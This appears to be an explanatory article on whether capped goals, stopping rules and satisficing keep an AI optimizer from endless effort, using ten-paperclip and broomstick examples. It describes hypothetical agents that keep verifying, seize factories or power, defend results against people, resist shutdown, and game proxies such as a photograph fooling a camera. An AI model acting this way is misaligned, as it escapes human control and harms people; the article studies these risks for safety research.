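# Telling an AI to stop when the target is reached: stopping rules, satisficing and their limits

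## What it means to tell an optimizer to stop

An optimizer is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on some measure. A chess program, for example, compares moves by their estimated chance of winning. Researchers in AI safety have long worried about what a very capable optimizer would do with an open-ended goal. An agent with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible could always use more wire, energy and factory space, and would never have made enough paperclips. An obvious remedy is to give the agent a finite target, such as ten paperclips, and tell it to stop when it gets there.

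The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a paperclip-making AI in a 2003 essay and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of that book, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and suggests research into better ways to specify such "limited" goals. A baker can follow the instruction "make ten and then stop" as given, but an optimizer runs on a measure and a search procedure. Someone has to decide which part of the optimizer "stop" refers to, and different decisions produce agents that behave quite differently.

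### The basic terms

The target is the finite result the optimizer must bring about, here ten paperclips. The stopping rule is the condition under which it stops acting or searching. "Halt when the counter reads ten" is a rule for acting, and "take the first plan that works" is a rule for searching. An agent can have one kind of rule without the other. For example, it might stop searching within a second but choose a plan that takes forty years to carry out.

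Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the standard of the agent's goal. A designer could assign ten paperclips a utility of 1 and every other result a utility of 0. Since an agent can rarely be certain of a plan's outcome, decision theorists score plans by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If a plan has a 96% chance of yielding ten paperclips and a 4% chance of yielding nine, its expected utility is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.96. With utilities of 1 and 0, expected utility is just the probability of success. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the plan with the highest expected utility.

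A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. If people want ten paperclips, for example, the proxy might be the number of paperclip shapes that a program counts in a camera's images, because a computer has no direct access to how many paperclips exist.

### Why a stop looks attractive

Part of the appeal of telling an optimizer to stop comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), lists self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources among these means. For example, an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026)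 disputes self-improvement. Bales and colleagues summarize an earlier version of its argument, which is that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so may treat improvement as a risk. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) makes a strong form of the convergence claim, that an advanced AI would likely pursue unsafe subgoals as effective means to any goal, including making paperclips. Bales and colleagues claim this only for "a wide variety" of goals, and point out that resources are less helpful to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. That exception matters here because an agent that has to make ten paperclips and then do nothing has a goal that resembles the theorem prover's at first and the idle agent's afterwards.

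The other worry is Goodhart's law. *The SatisfIA project*, the website of a project on safer designs for AI agents, gives its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy tends to track what people want in the situations its designer had in mind, but an optimizer looks for high scores wherever they occur, including in situations the designer never considered, where the proxy no longer tracks what people want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for in-game points, which seemed a reasonable proxy for racing well, but it steered in circles to keep collecting points instead of winning. A finite target removes the incentive to collect points forever, but it does not by itself fix the proxy, since a photograph of ten paperclips held in front of the camera still produces a count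 of exactly ten.

### Simon's satisficing

The idea of settling for "good enough" is older than AI safety. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, developed it in the 1950s to explain how people make decisions. Economists of the time assumed that people could rank every outcome and work out which action leads to the best one. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* summarizes his objection that information about alternatives is costly and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions. People therefore "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

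In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon gives the example of someone selling a house. The seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. Psychologists call such a boundary an aspiration level. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that rating prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation when extra money matters less and less.

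The method reduces the amount of search needed. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two middle-game positions. He also compared the method to linear programming, a branch of applied mathematics in which finding a feasible plan (one that meets all the constraints) is a separate task from finding the optimal plan. A satisficer treats a good enough payoff as one more constraint, so it can stop once a plan meets them all, without checking whether a better plan exists.

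*Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) turned this into an algorithm for simulated managers, who examine options in sequence, compare each with an aspiration level, and stop at the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, a feature of Simon's account that later discussions often drop. For example, a house seller who gets three high offers in a morning starts to hold out for more. This adjustment would be unwelcome in an agent that is supposed to stop at ten paperclips, because it could raise the agent's target.

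How much searching the rule saves depends on the aspiration level. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward, like a row of slot machines. If the aspiration level lies between the best action's chance and the second best's, only the best action clears it, so satisficing is the same as optimizing. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, found in simulations that an agent whose aspiration level no action can reach keeps exploring and never settles on one.

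Simon wanted to model choice by organisms with limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation, not to propose a safety measure. He suggested that such models might guide the design of computers, in the hope of making them less "moronic" at the tasks they handled badly. His rule takes the first option above the threshold, with no preference for modest or harmless ones. *The SatisfIA project* accepts that satisficing can describe human behavior well but declines to adopt it for AI agents, on the ground that it leaves the problem of Goodhart's law unchanged.

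### Two agents under one name

Writers on AI use "satisficer" for two designs that are easy to confuse. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes them using the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron with water. To make a capped maximizer, the designer caps the broomstick's utility at 1, which it gets for a cauldron at least 90% full, but the broomstick still picks the plan with the highest expected utility. To make a threshold satisficer, the designer changes how the broomstick chooses, so that any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 is acceptable.

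The formulas for a capped maximizer and a threshold satisficer differ only in where the limit applies. *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, a question on a discussion forum, gives both, where U is utility, t is a level and E is the expected value. The capped maximizer looks for the plan with the largest E[min(U, t)], which limits the utility of each outcome before averaging. The threshold satisficer uses min(E[U], t), which limits the average, so every plan whose expected utility is at least t is equally good.

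Suppose an agent with a wire-bending machine is considering three plans. It assigns utility 1 to exactly ten paperclips and 0 to anything else. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Expected utility | Capped maximizer | Threshold satisficer (level 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten, count once, halt | 0.96 | passes over | accepts |
| Make ten, recount a hundred times, replace any faulty ones, halt | 0.99 | passes over | accepts |
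| Make ten, build a laboratory to inspect and replace them | 0.9999 | chooses | accepts |

The capped maximizer builds the laboratory because the cap limits the value of ten paperclips, but not the value of being more certain it has them. The threshold satisficer will count once and stop if it takes the first acceptable plan it finds and its search happens to start with simple plans, but building the laboratory meets the threshold too. Simon noticed the same gap in his chess example. Without a theory of the order in which a player examines moves, it is very hard to predict which satisfactory move the player will choose.

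The two agents also treat long shots differently, so a threshold satisficer isn't simply a capped maximizer that makes less effort. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips, with no upper limit, and a plan has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of producing none. Its expected utility is 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 accepts the plan, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. A maximizer whose utility is capped at 10 counts the 1,000 paperclips as 10, gives the plan a score of 0.1, and prefers nearly any ordinary plan for making paperclips. A designer can also combine a cap with a threshold, as in Arbital's second broomstick and the satisficer in the table, which both have a threshold and a utility of either 0 or 1.

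Both ideas appear in earlier form in Simon's work. The 1955 paper uses payoffs of 1 and 0, and an earlier draft with the same title, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon 1953), includes a rule that accepts an action if its expected payoff is at least some constant k. Simon, however, combined the payoffs of 1 and 0 with a demanding search rule, which looks for an action whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. A chooser who finds one has nothing to gain from more information, but an agent that can never quite rule out a miscount can't be sure of that.

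*Defining a limited satisficer* uses "satisficer" more loosely, to mean an agent that tries to achieve its goal without making huge changes to the universe. That is closer to what most people hope for when they ask for ten paperclips, and neither a cap nor a threshold provides it.

### Where to put the stop

A designer can build the stop into the goal. The cap does this, and so does narrowing what the goal covers. Arbital uses the word "task" only for a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible while working on a limited region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "As many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time. "Ten paperclips on this table by one o'clock" seems much closer, though whether it limits effort depends on how the agent chooses its plans.

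A stop can also apply to that choice of plans. The threshold is a stop of this kind, as are the various designs for mild optimization, which pursue a goal well enough without searching for extreme ways to improve the score. Arbital cautions that an agent with a sensible threshold for paperclips may still contain a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, and the threshold on paperclips does not limit that subprocess.

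The limit can also lie outside the goal, as with a timer that cuts the power at one o'clock, a fixed allowance of energy or computing time, or a person with a switch. A deadline can go in either place, which causes some confusion. In the goal "Make ten paperclips by one o'clock", the deadline determines which paperclips count but doesn't restrict what the agent does after one. A timer on the power supply ends the agent's activity whatever its goal is, provided the timer works and the agent has started nothing that will keep running without it.

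The remaining place to apply a stop is the training process that produces the agent. Bales and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a process in which a system attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and training then modifies the system so that it will do the task better. Over many rounds this amounts to a search for behavior that scores well, so the training process is itself an optimizer and the reward is its proxy. Developers can halt training early, hoping to end the search before the system has learned to exploit the gaps between the reward and what they wanted. Halting training does not determine what the finished agent will do, and a system trained only briefly to make paperclips might still make them without end.

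Training also makes it harder to build a stop into a system's goal or its choice of plans, because developers do not write either of these directly. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a virtual world. It picked up shields for protection, and kept doing so in places without monsters, where this was a waste of effort. Developers could likewise reward a system for making ten paperclips and halting, watch it do so in every trial, and still not know whether it had learned to stop at ten or some other habit that looked the same in those trials.

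## Why a capped goal gives no reason to halt

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that manages a factory and has the goal of making at least one million paperclips. He argues that it may carry on after making a million instead of halting, because it knows about its paperclips only through perceptions and memories, which could be wrong. A reasonable agent would always assign some probability, however small, to not having made a million yet. Every further paperclip lowers that probability, and the agent loses nothing by making it, since the wire and electricity it uses don't count against its goal.

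If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, the agent stops making them at one million because extras would spoil the result. But it can keep recounting them, inspect each for defects, and build more computers to work out how it might have failed. A looser target of 999,000 to 1,001,000 has the same problem, because the agent can't be certain that the number is within the range. Such an agent would "obsessively count" its paperclips, in the words of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post about agents with limited goals. Bostrom calls this danger infrastructure profusion, in which the harm comes from the factories and computers that serve the goal.

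This continued effort to become more certain is a verification loop. Bostrom limits his claim to maximizers powerful enough to overcome any opposition, and he makes an exception for agents whose goals penalize wide-ranging effects on the world. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing models show anything like the loop.

### The broomstick and the cauldron

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the same argument with the sorcerer's apprentice. In his Stanford talk *AI Alignment*, he gives the broomstick a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. He argues that this goal leaves out other things people care about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies. He also argues that it limits utility without limiting effort. A robot with galaxy-scale technology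 could pour huge volumes of water onto the cauldron to make it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, traces the lack of a limit on effort to the word "expected" in "expected utility". Although the broomstick doesn't get a point for each bucket, if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. Some doubt remains because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Arbital adds that the broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or a memory error might have given it a false record of what it did.

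If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, a plan's expected utility is the probability the agent assigns to its success. Suppose one plan ends in halting and has a probability ε of failing. Another plan takes one more useful step before halting, which lowers the probability of failure to ε′. The longer plan has a higher expected utility by ε − ε′, so a maximizer prefers it, however small the difference. If another useful step is available, the same comparison favors an even longer plan.

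Arbital describes the result as an infinite series of policies, in which each policy takes more effort than the last and is preferable to it. No policy in the series is best, so a perfect maximizer with unlimited resources would have no plan to choose. A real agent has limited resources, so it would end up exerting as much effort as it can.

The claim that p never reaches 1 follows from Cromwell's rule, which is that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Someone who assigns a claim a probability of 0 can't learn that it is true. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends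 on the evidence, so a probability of 0 stays at 0.

The same formula shows why favorable evidence never makes the agent certain. Suppose the ten-paperclip agent starts with odds of 1 to 99 that its batch is faulty. A good batch always passes inspection, and a faulty batch passes one time in ten. After one pass, the odds of a fault fall to 1 to 990, and after a second, independent pass, to 1 to 9,900. Each pass divides the odds by ten, so they never reach zero.

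### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent takes the plan with the highest expected utility.
2. It never assigns success a probability of exactly 1.
3. Some action open to it would raise that probability.
4. Nothing else the agent values counts against taking the action.

An agent that doesn't maximize may halt with a 0.99 chance of success, because that can be good enough for it. An agent that tries to maximize but searches poorly may halt too. Soares's broomstick considers only as many actions as time allows, so it could halt because it missed an action that would still help. A better searcher would find that action, so a designer can't rely on poor search to make a more capable agent halt.

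A designer could get around Cromwell's rule by programming the agent to treat a count of ten as proof that it has made ten paperclips. The agent would then stop, but it could no longer learn that it had miscounted. If it had made only nine, it would still assign a probability of 1 to having made ten, even after its owner laid the nine out in a row. The designer could instead define success as a reading of ten in the agent's own memory, but Bostrom's discussion of an AI that seeks only its own reward signal suggests that the agent would still have a reason to keep acting. Bostrom's AI would gain from reducing the risk of a future disruption to its signal, for example by building backup systems. An agent that has to keep a memory reading at ten would likewise gain from protecting that memory.

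The available mathematics does not establish the premise that some action always helps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, gives a more limited result. If an agent gains new policies while its old ones remain available without added penalty and keep their values, the highest expected value it can reach, or approach as closely as it likes, does not fall. That value may stay the same, so the result does not show that the extra options bring a gain.

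*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar point about information when discussing Good's theorem. Free information never takes away an agent's choices, because the agent can always act as it would have without it. The paper accepts that information is almost never literally free and treats the theorem as a useful idealization. The ten-paperclip agent could therefore reach a point where no further check would help. Halting and checking would then have equal expected utility, so the goal would give the agent no reason to choose one over the other.

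Some actions would lower the chance of success. Handling the paperclips could bend one, and taking over a power station could prompt people to switch the agent off. A maximizer avoids such actions, but it keeps acting as long as at least one other action would raise the chance of success.

### Three ways to buy certainty

The simplest way for the agent to become more certain is to check the result and repair any fault. Checking alone doesn't raise expected utility. If the agent thinks there is a 99% chance of ten good paperclips, a count may raise or lower that figure, but the possible results average out to 99%, because counting paperclips doesn't change how many there are. An agent that finds and replaces a broken paperclip turns a failure into a success, so checking raises expected utility only while repair is possible.

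The agent can also make success more likely by making spares. If the goal is at least ten paperclips, it can make an eleventh and a twelfth. If the goal is exactly ten, extra paperclips would count as a failure, but the agent can keep extra wire and a second bending machine. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of breaking down before the job ends, and breakdowns are independent. Two machines then have a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 chance of both failing, and three have a one-in-a-million chance of all failing. In the MIRI talk, the broomstick builds several other agents so that the cauldron will still end up full if something happens to the original. Yudkowsky stresses that it needs no drive to survive or reproduce to do this, because more agents make a full cauldron more likely. An agent with a target of exactly ten paperclips would have to keep any spare agents idle unless it failed, or together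 they would make too many.

The agent can also defend a result it has already achieved. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence whose only concern is to paint a particular car red. It could use extra energy to make sure the car was red and build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with something to defend until the end of time might prepare for distant aliens arriving millions of years from now.

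An AI has more reason to defend its result if the result has to last. If the goal only requires the car to have been red at some moment, repainting it later doesn't matter. But suppose the car has to stay red, and the chance that somebody repaints it is one in a million each year. The chance that it stays red for a million years is then about 37%. Defenses that reduce the yearly risk to one in ten million raise that to about 90%. This increases expected utility by more than half of the maximum, whereas recounting ten paperclips may increase the chance of success only very slightly.

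Guarding the paperclips also brings the agent into conflict with people more directly than counting them does. A person who might recycle the ten paperclips or switch off the agent is a risk to the result, just as rust is.

### Ten paperclips and a faulty camera

Suppose the agent has made its ten paperclips and estimates a 1% chance that something is wrong with them. Each check finds and repairs 90% of the faults that remain. The first check adds 0.009 to the chance of success and leaves a 0.001 chance of error. The second check removes 0.0009 of that, and the nth check adds 0.009 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹. Together the checks can never add more than the original 0.01, but each one adds something, so if the agent's goal doesn't penalize checking, the agent always has a reason to check again.

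A very small penalty for each check changes this. The table shows what happens if each check reduces the agent's utility by 0.000001, so that avoiding one check is worth as much to the agent as a one-in-a-million chance of success.

| Check | Error left afterwards | Gain from the check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008999 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.000899 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.000089 |
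| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | −0.0000001 |

The agent stops after the fourth check, when its chance of success is 0.999999, because the penalty for a fifth check would be slightly larger than the gain. If a designer set the penalty too high, say at 0.01 per check, the agent would not make even the first check, which adds only 0.009.

The calculation assumes that each check has a fresh chance of finding whatever the earlier ones missed, but real checks often share a weakness. Suppose a smudge on the camera lens looks like a paperclip, so the agent always counts nine paperclips as ten. It can recount a hundred times with that camera and get ten every time, without getting any closer to detecting the smudge.

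Suppose the agent gives this kind of shared error a probability of 0.001, in addition to the 1% chance of an ordinary error. Four recounts reduce the chance of an ordinary error to 0.000001, as before, but the chance of a shared error stays at 0.001, a thousand times larger. Unlimited further recounts could add at most 0.000001 to the chance of success. If weighing the paperclips finds and repairs 90% of the shared errors, it adds 0.0009. This gain is 900 times what the agent loses by making a check, so even an agent that has stopped recounting has reason to build or buy a scale.

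The scale and the camera may send their readings to the same computer, and a fault there could corrupt both. A second computer would help, but the agent's memory of having compared the two might be false, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that has only hallucinated its paperclips. The agent might even have reasoned wrongly about what could go wrong. If it could only recount, it would do little harm. But to rule out errors common to all its instruments, it has a use for different equipment and more computing power, so a verification loop could use up materials and energy as well as time.

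The checks the agent can think of may miss some errors. Bostrom answers that the agent could expand its computing hardware and search for new ways to reduce that risk. The search is worthwhile to a maximizer if it has any chance of finding a useful check and doesn't require the agent to give up anything it values.

### When a check is not worth its cost

The forum post *Chaining the evil genie* gives the common-sense reply to this argument. It considers a paperclip maximizer that has access to a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip. The post argues that the AI would have little reason to take over the world, even if it could, because it already has the machine it needs. A bounded goal cuts the value of taking over the world from nearly infinite to almost nothing.

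The post is right about the size of the gain, which matters when a drastic plan could fail. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of ending up with ten good paperclips. It could instead try to seize the world's factories, with a 1% chance of succeeding and no paperclips if it fails. An agent that values every extra paperclip equally would accept the gamble if success brought it a trillion paperclips. A capped maximizer would refuse, as it would other long shots, because the attempt is worth at most 0.01 to it, compared with 0.99 for not trying.

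A more capable agent, though, might expect a 2% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes and only a 1% chance that a takeover would fail. The takeover then offers better odds of making ten paperclips. The cap makes the agent cautious about risky plans, but it does not make it prefer modest ones. If the agent values only success, it will choose whichever plan is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is one in a trillion.

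One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* makes a related reply, arguing that limited matter, energy and time never allow true maximization, and that nobody would pay the electricity bill of an AI that never stopped optimizing. But the owner pays that bill, so it matters to the agent only if the agent values the owner's money or if an unpaid bill would threaten the paperclips, for example because the power company would cut off the supply. In the second case, the agent has a reason to secure its own power supply.

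A limit on resources also doesn't, by itself, give the agent a reason to stop before they run out. Suppose the agent has enough electricity for a thousand checks and places no value on leaving any unused. It will make all thousand, since each adds something. If each check instead lowers its utility by 0.000001 units, it stops after four, even with electricity for another 996. Sensible agents do stop when further checking isn't worthwhile, but only when they value what checking uses up.

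In his MIRI talk, Yudkowsky shows how a penalty for impact could be written into the goal. The broomstick's utility becomes 1 minus its impact on the world if the cauldron is full, and 0 minus its impact if it is empty. An extra bucket that floods the workshop now lowers the score. But impact is hard to measure. One measure counts how many things in the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. It stops working once the agent learns about gravity, because every particle it moves slightly affects every other particle within reach, so every action gets the same penalty.

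Another measure adds up how far everything moves from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This could reward the agent for canceling the good effects of its work. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer but makes sure the patient still dies, so that the death statistics don't change. The measure also fails for chaotic systems such as the weather. If any small disturbance leads to completely different weather a year later, the agent can rearrange the atmosphere at almost no extra penalty. A penalty therefore has the same weakness as any other proxy. If a designer penalizes the ten-paperclip agent only for using electricity, the agent can use less of it by persuading people to count the paperclips by hand.

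Developers might instead train an AI to dislike effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares describe giving an AI practice problems and penalizing it for doing more than a problem required, or for persisting with problems that would take too much effort. They expect this to produce only a "surface patch" that would not survive as the AI became superintelligent, mainly because pushing the world in some direction seems to them a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing it a little and not too much. They base this prediction on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, not on an experiment. They also doubt that companies would try this training, since agents that persist at hard problems are more profitable.

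They make another point that holds even if the dislike of effort is real. A smarter agent with more resources needs less effort for each check, so the effort penalty per check is smaller. How much this matters depends on how quickly the gains from further checks shrink. In the table, each check removes 90% of the remaining error, so if the penalty were a million times smaller, the agent would make ten checks instead of four. But if the gains shrink more slowly, so that the error left after n checks is 0.01 divided by n + 1, the agent makes 99 checks at a penalty of 0.000001 each, and 99,999 when the penalty is a million times smaller.

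### Competing goals

Most people stop checking the front door because they want to go to bed, not because they have assigned a cost to checking. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* lists modest goals that people hold at the same time, such as having enough food, staying warm and caring for their families. Time spent on one goal is taken from the others, so checking has what economists call an opportunity cost, even if nobody writes it down.

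The ten-paperclip agent can face the same kind of trade-off. Suppose it also values pins at 0.000001 units of utility each, and one check takes as long as making one pin. The figures are then the same as in the table, and the agent switches to making pins after the fourth check, so it stops checking but keeps working. If there is no limit on how many pins it values, it can keep using wire and factory space indefinitely.

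Adding a second capped goal doesn't make the agent stop. Suppose it has to make exactly ten paperclips and exactly ten pins. It will recount the paperclips until an hour spent on the pins would add more to its expected utility, then switch to the pins, and later switch back. Each goal limits the time the agent spends on the other, but neither gives it a reason to leave an hour unused. More computers and instruments would let it check both more thoroughly, so it has a reason to acquire them under either goal.

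A repeated order gives the agent stronger reasons for restraint. If it has to make ten paperclips every day, an hour spent recounting today's batch delays tomorrow's. Trying to take over a power station could also provoke people to shut the agent down, which would prevent every later batch. After a few hundred recounts, even a slim chance of being shut down might outweigh the remaining chance of a miscount. This restraint weakens as the agent becomes harder to stop. The repeated order also gives the agent more reason to keep running, because it has future batches to make as well as today's to protect.

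Some goals directly conflict with using resources. An agent that values ten paperclips and an intact forest will not cut down the forest to build an inspection laboratory if it values the trees more than the tiny gain in certainty about the paperclips. But fire, disease and logging can still destroy the forest. The agent can make the forest's survival more likely with firebreaks, watchtowers and guards, and it has to get the materials for them somewhere else.

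## What a "good enough" threshold permits

A threshold satisficer accepts any plan for which E[U | plan] ≥ t. With a threshold of 0.95, a plan with a 99.9999% chance of producing ten paperclips passes, but it doesn't rank above one with a 95% chance. Once the agent is 95% sure, it has no reason to recount, so the verification loop never starts.

The designer's choice of t determines how much checking the agent does. In the earlier example of the faulty batch, the agent needs no checks to reach 0.95, one to reach 0.999 and two to reach 0.9999. If there is also a 0.001 chance of a smudged lens, recounting alone can't reach 0.9999, so the agent would look for a scale or a second camera, much as a maximizer would.

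If no plan reaches the threshold, the agent needs another instruction. It could do nothing, or lower the threshold, as Simon's house seller would after a run of poor offers. It could also take the best plan available, but then it becomes a maximizer whenever its task is hard.

A threshold limits how much success an agent requires, but not how much effort it will make to get there. One commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* imagines a satisficer facing a rival that wants the opposite result. The satisficer does little as long as it meets its threshold, but if the rival makes that difficult, it will use everything it has to stop the rival. For the ten-paperclip agent, the rival could be a cleaner who keeps throwing the paperclips away.

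### No ranking among acceptable plans

The threshold permits any plan that is likely enough to yield ten paperclips. The agent can make ten and halt, make ten and flood the workshop without letting the water reach them, or seize a factory and make them there. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) calls satisficers "underdefined" because many pathological behaviors are compatible with their design. Armstrong argues that a designer who wants the restrained agent people usually have in mind has to define it and write it into the program.

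The number of acceptable plans can be very large. Suppose that the workshop contains ten other machines and that leaving them on doesn't affect the paperclips. One acceptable plan then becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, one for each combination of machines left on or off. Only one of these leaves every machine off, so an agent choosing uniformly at random would almost certainly leave something running. Real search methods don't choose uniformly, so this isn't an estimate of risk, but the threshold does nothing to favor the plan that leaves every machine off.

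Another commenter on Armstrong's post describes a satisficer as a function that scores plans, a threshold, and an order in which the agent considers them. Anyone who knows all three can work out which plan the agent will take. The commenter calls a satisficer "well-behaved" if it considers plans in order of increasing effort and harm to others. Asked to keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains early on, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never reach that plan.

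But the agent needs a measure of effort and harm to put plans in this order. Taking the first acceptable plan then amounts to minimizing that measure among all the acceptable plans, as the commenter recognizes. So the agent is again optimizing, now for a new proxy, and it will favor plans whose harm the measure doesn't capture. Mainly to keep the computation simple, the commenter suggests a looser order in which effort only tends to increase.

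A third commenter points out that people who expect satisficers to be harmless assume that disturbing the outside world takes effort. If it takes very little, "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" are almost equally easy, and the agent may choose whichever its search finds first.

Armstrong distinguishes "un-optimised" agents from "anti-optimised" ones. An ordinary satisficer is un-optimised above its threshold. It has no incentive to transform the world, but it loses nothing by doing so. An anti-optimised agent would score worse for transforming the world than for reaching the goal lazily. Such an agent is harder to design, because the penalty has to cover every route to a large effect, including small actions such as starting another program that does the rest.

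*Defining a limited satisficer* lists some properties such an agent might have. Other agents, whatever their goals, should gain little from changing the satisficer's goal, and learning that it exists should tell them little about the future. It should offer little help to a maximizer with the same goal and little resistance to an agent with the opposite goal. Such an agent would let the cleaner throw the paperclips away. The list describes a result without a method for achieving it, and Armstrong notes that nobody may be able to measure large impacts.

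### Long shots and false readings

If utility is the number of paperclips, a threshold satisficer can accept plans far less likely to succeed than the earlier 1% chance of 1,000 paperclips. A plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise none, makes 10 on average. It gets the full score of 9 if the cap applies to the average, min(E[clips], 9), but only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if the cap applies to each outcome before averaging, E[min(clips, 9)].

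If the agent accepts only plans for which E[min(clips, 9)] is at least 8.5, no acceptable plan can have more than about a 6% chance of making nothing. This threshold excludes the long shots but still allows takeovers. A plan with a 99% chance of seizing a factory and making a million paperclips scores at least 8.91.

A plan can also meet a threshold on a proxy without giving people what they wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another case, designers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. It learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

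These systems learned by trying to increase their scores, and a threshold removes the pressure to find the highest possible score. An honest gardener who misses two tomatoes may now pass. But if the rule is "no more than two dry tomatoes in view", a gardener wearing a bucket also passes. Considering easy plans first could make this worse, because wearing a bucket takes less work than watering. Similarly, the paperclip agent might reach the plan of holding up a photograph of ten paperclips before any plan that involves bending wire.

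### Why having more outcomes matters

So far, this section has shown only that bad plans are possible. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to expect many goals to lead to one kind of choice. Turner and other colleagues had earlier shown that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to stay switched on and keep its options open. The 2022 paper extends this result beyond optimal agents to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including a satisficer that picks at random among the acceptable ones.

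"Power" in this work means, roughly, being able to achieve a wide range of goals. In one example, Pac-Man can turn left and die, or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. For most ways of assigning value to these three outcomes, the best one requires staying alive.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. The four outcomes have utilities of 10, 8, 3 and 1, assigned at random, so there are 24 possible assignments. The agent picks with equal probability among the outcomes that meet its threshold. The table shows how often it stays on at different thresholds. The last column is for a different agent, which considers shutdown first and chooses it whenever it meets the threshold.

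| Threshold | Acceptable outcomes | Deals where staying on is likelier | Deals with even chances | Deals where shutdown is likelier | Average chance of staying on | Average if the agent considers shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

With a threshold of 5, for example, two outcomes are acceptable. In half the deals shutdown is one of them, and in those deals the agent shuts down half the time. In the other deals it always stays on, so on average it stays on 75% of the time. This average is the same at every threshold because, across all the deals, the agent is equally likely to pick each of the four outcomes, and three of them require staying on. A maximizer also stays on in 75% of the deals, since it behaves like the satisficer in the top row.

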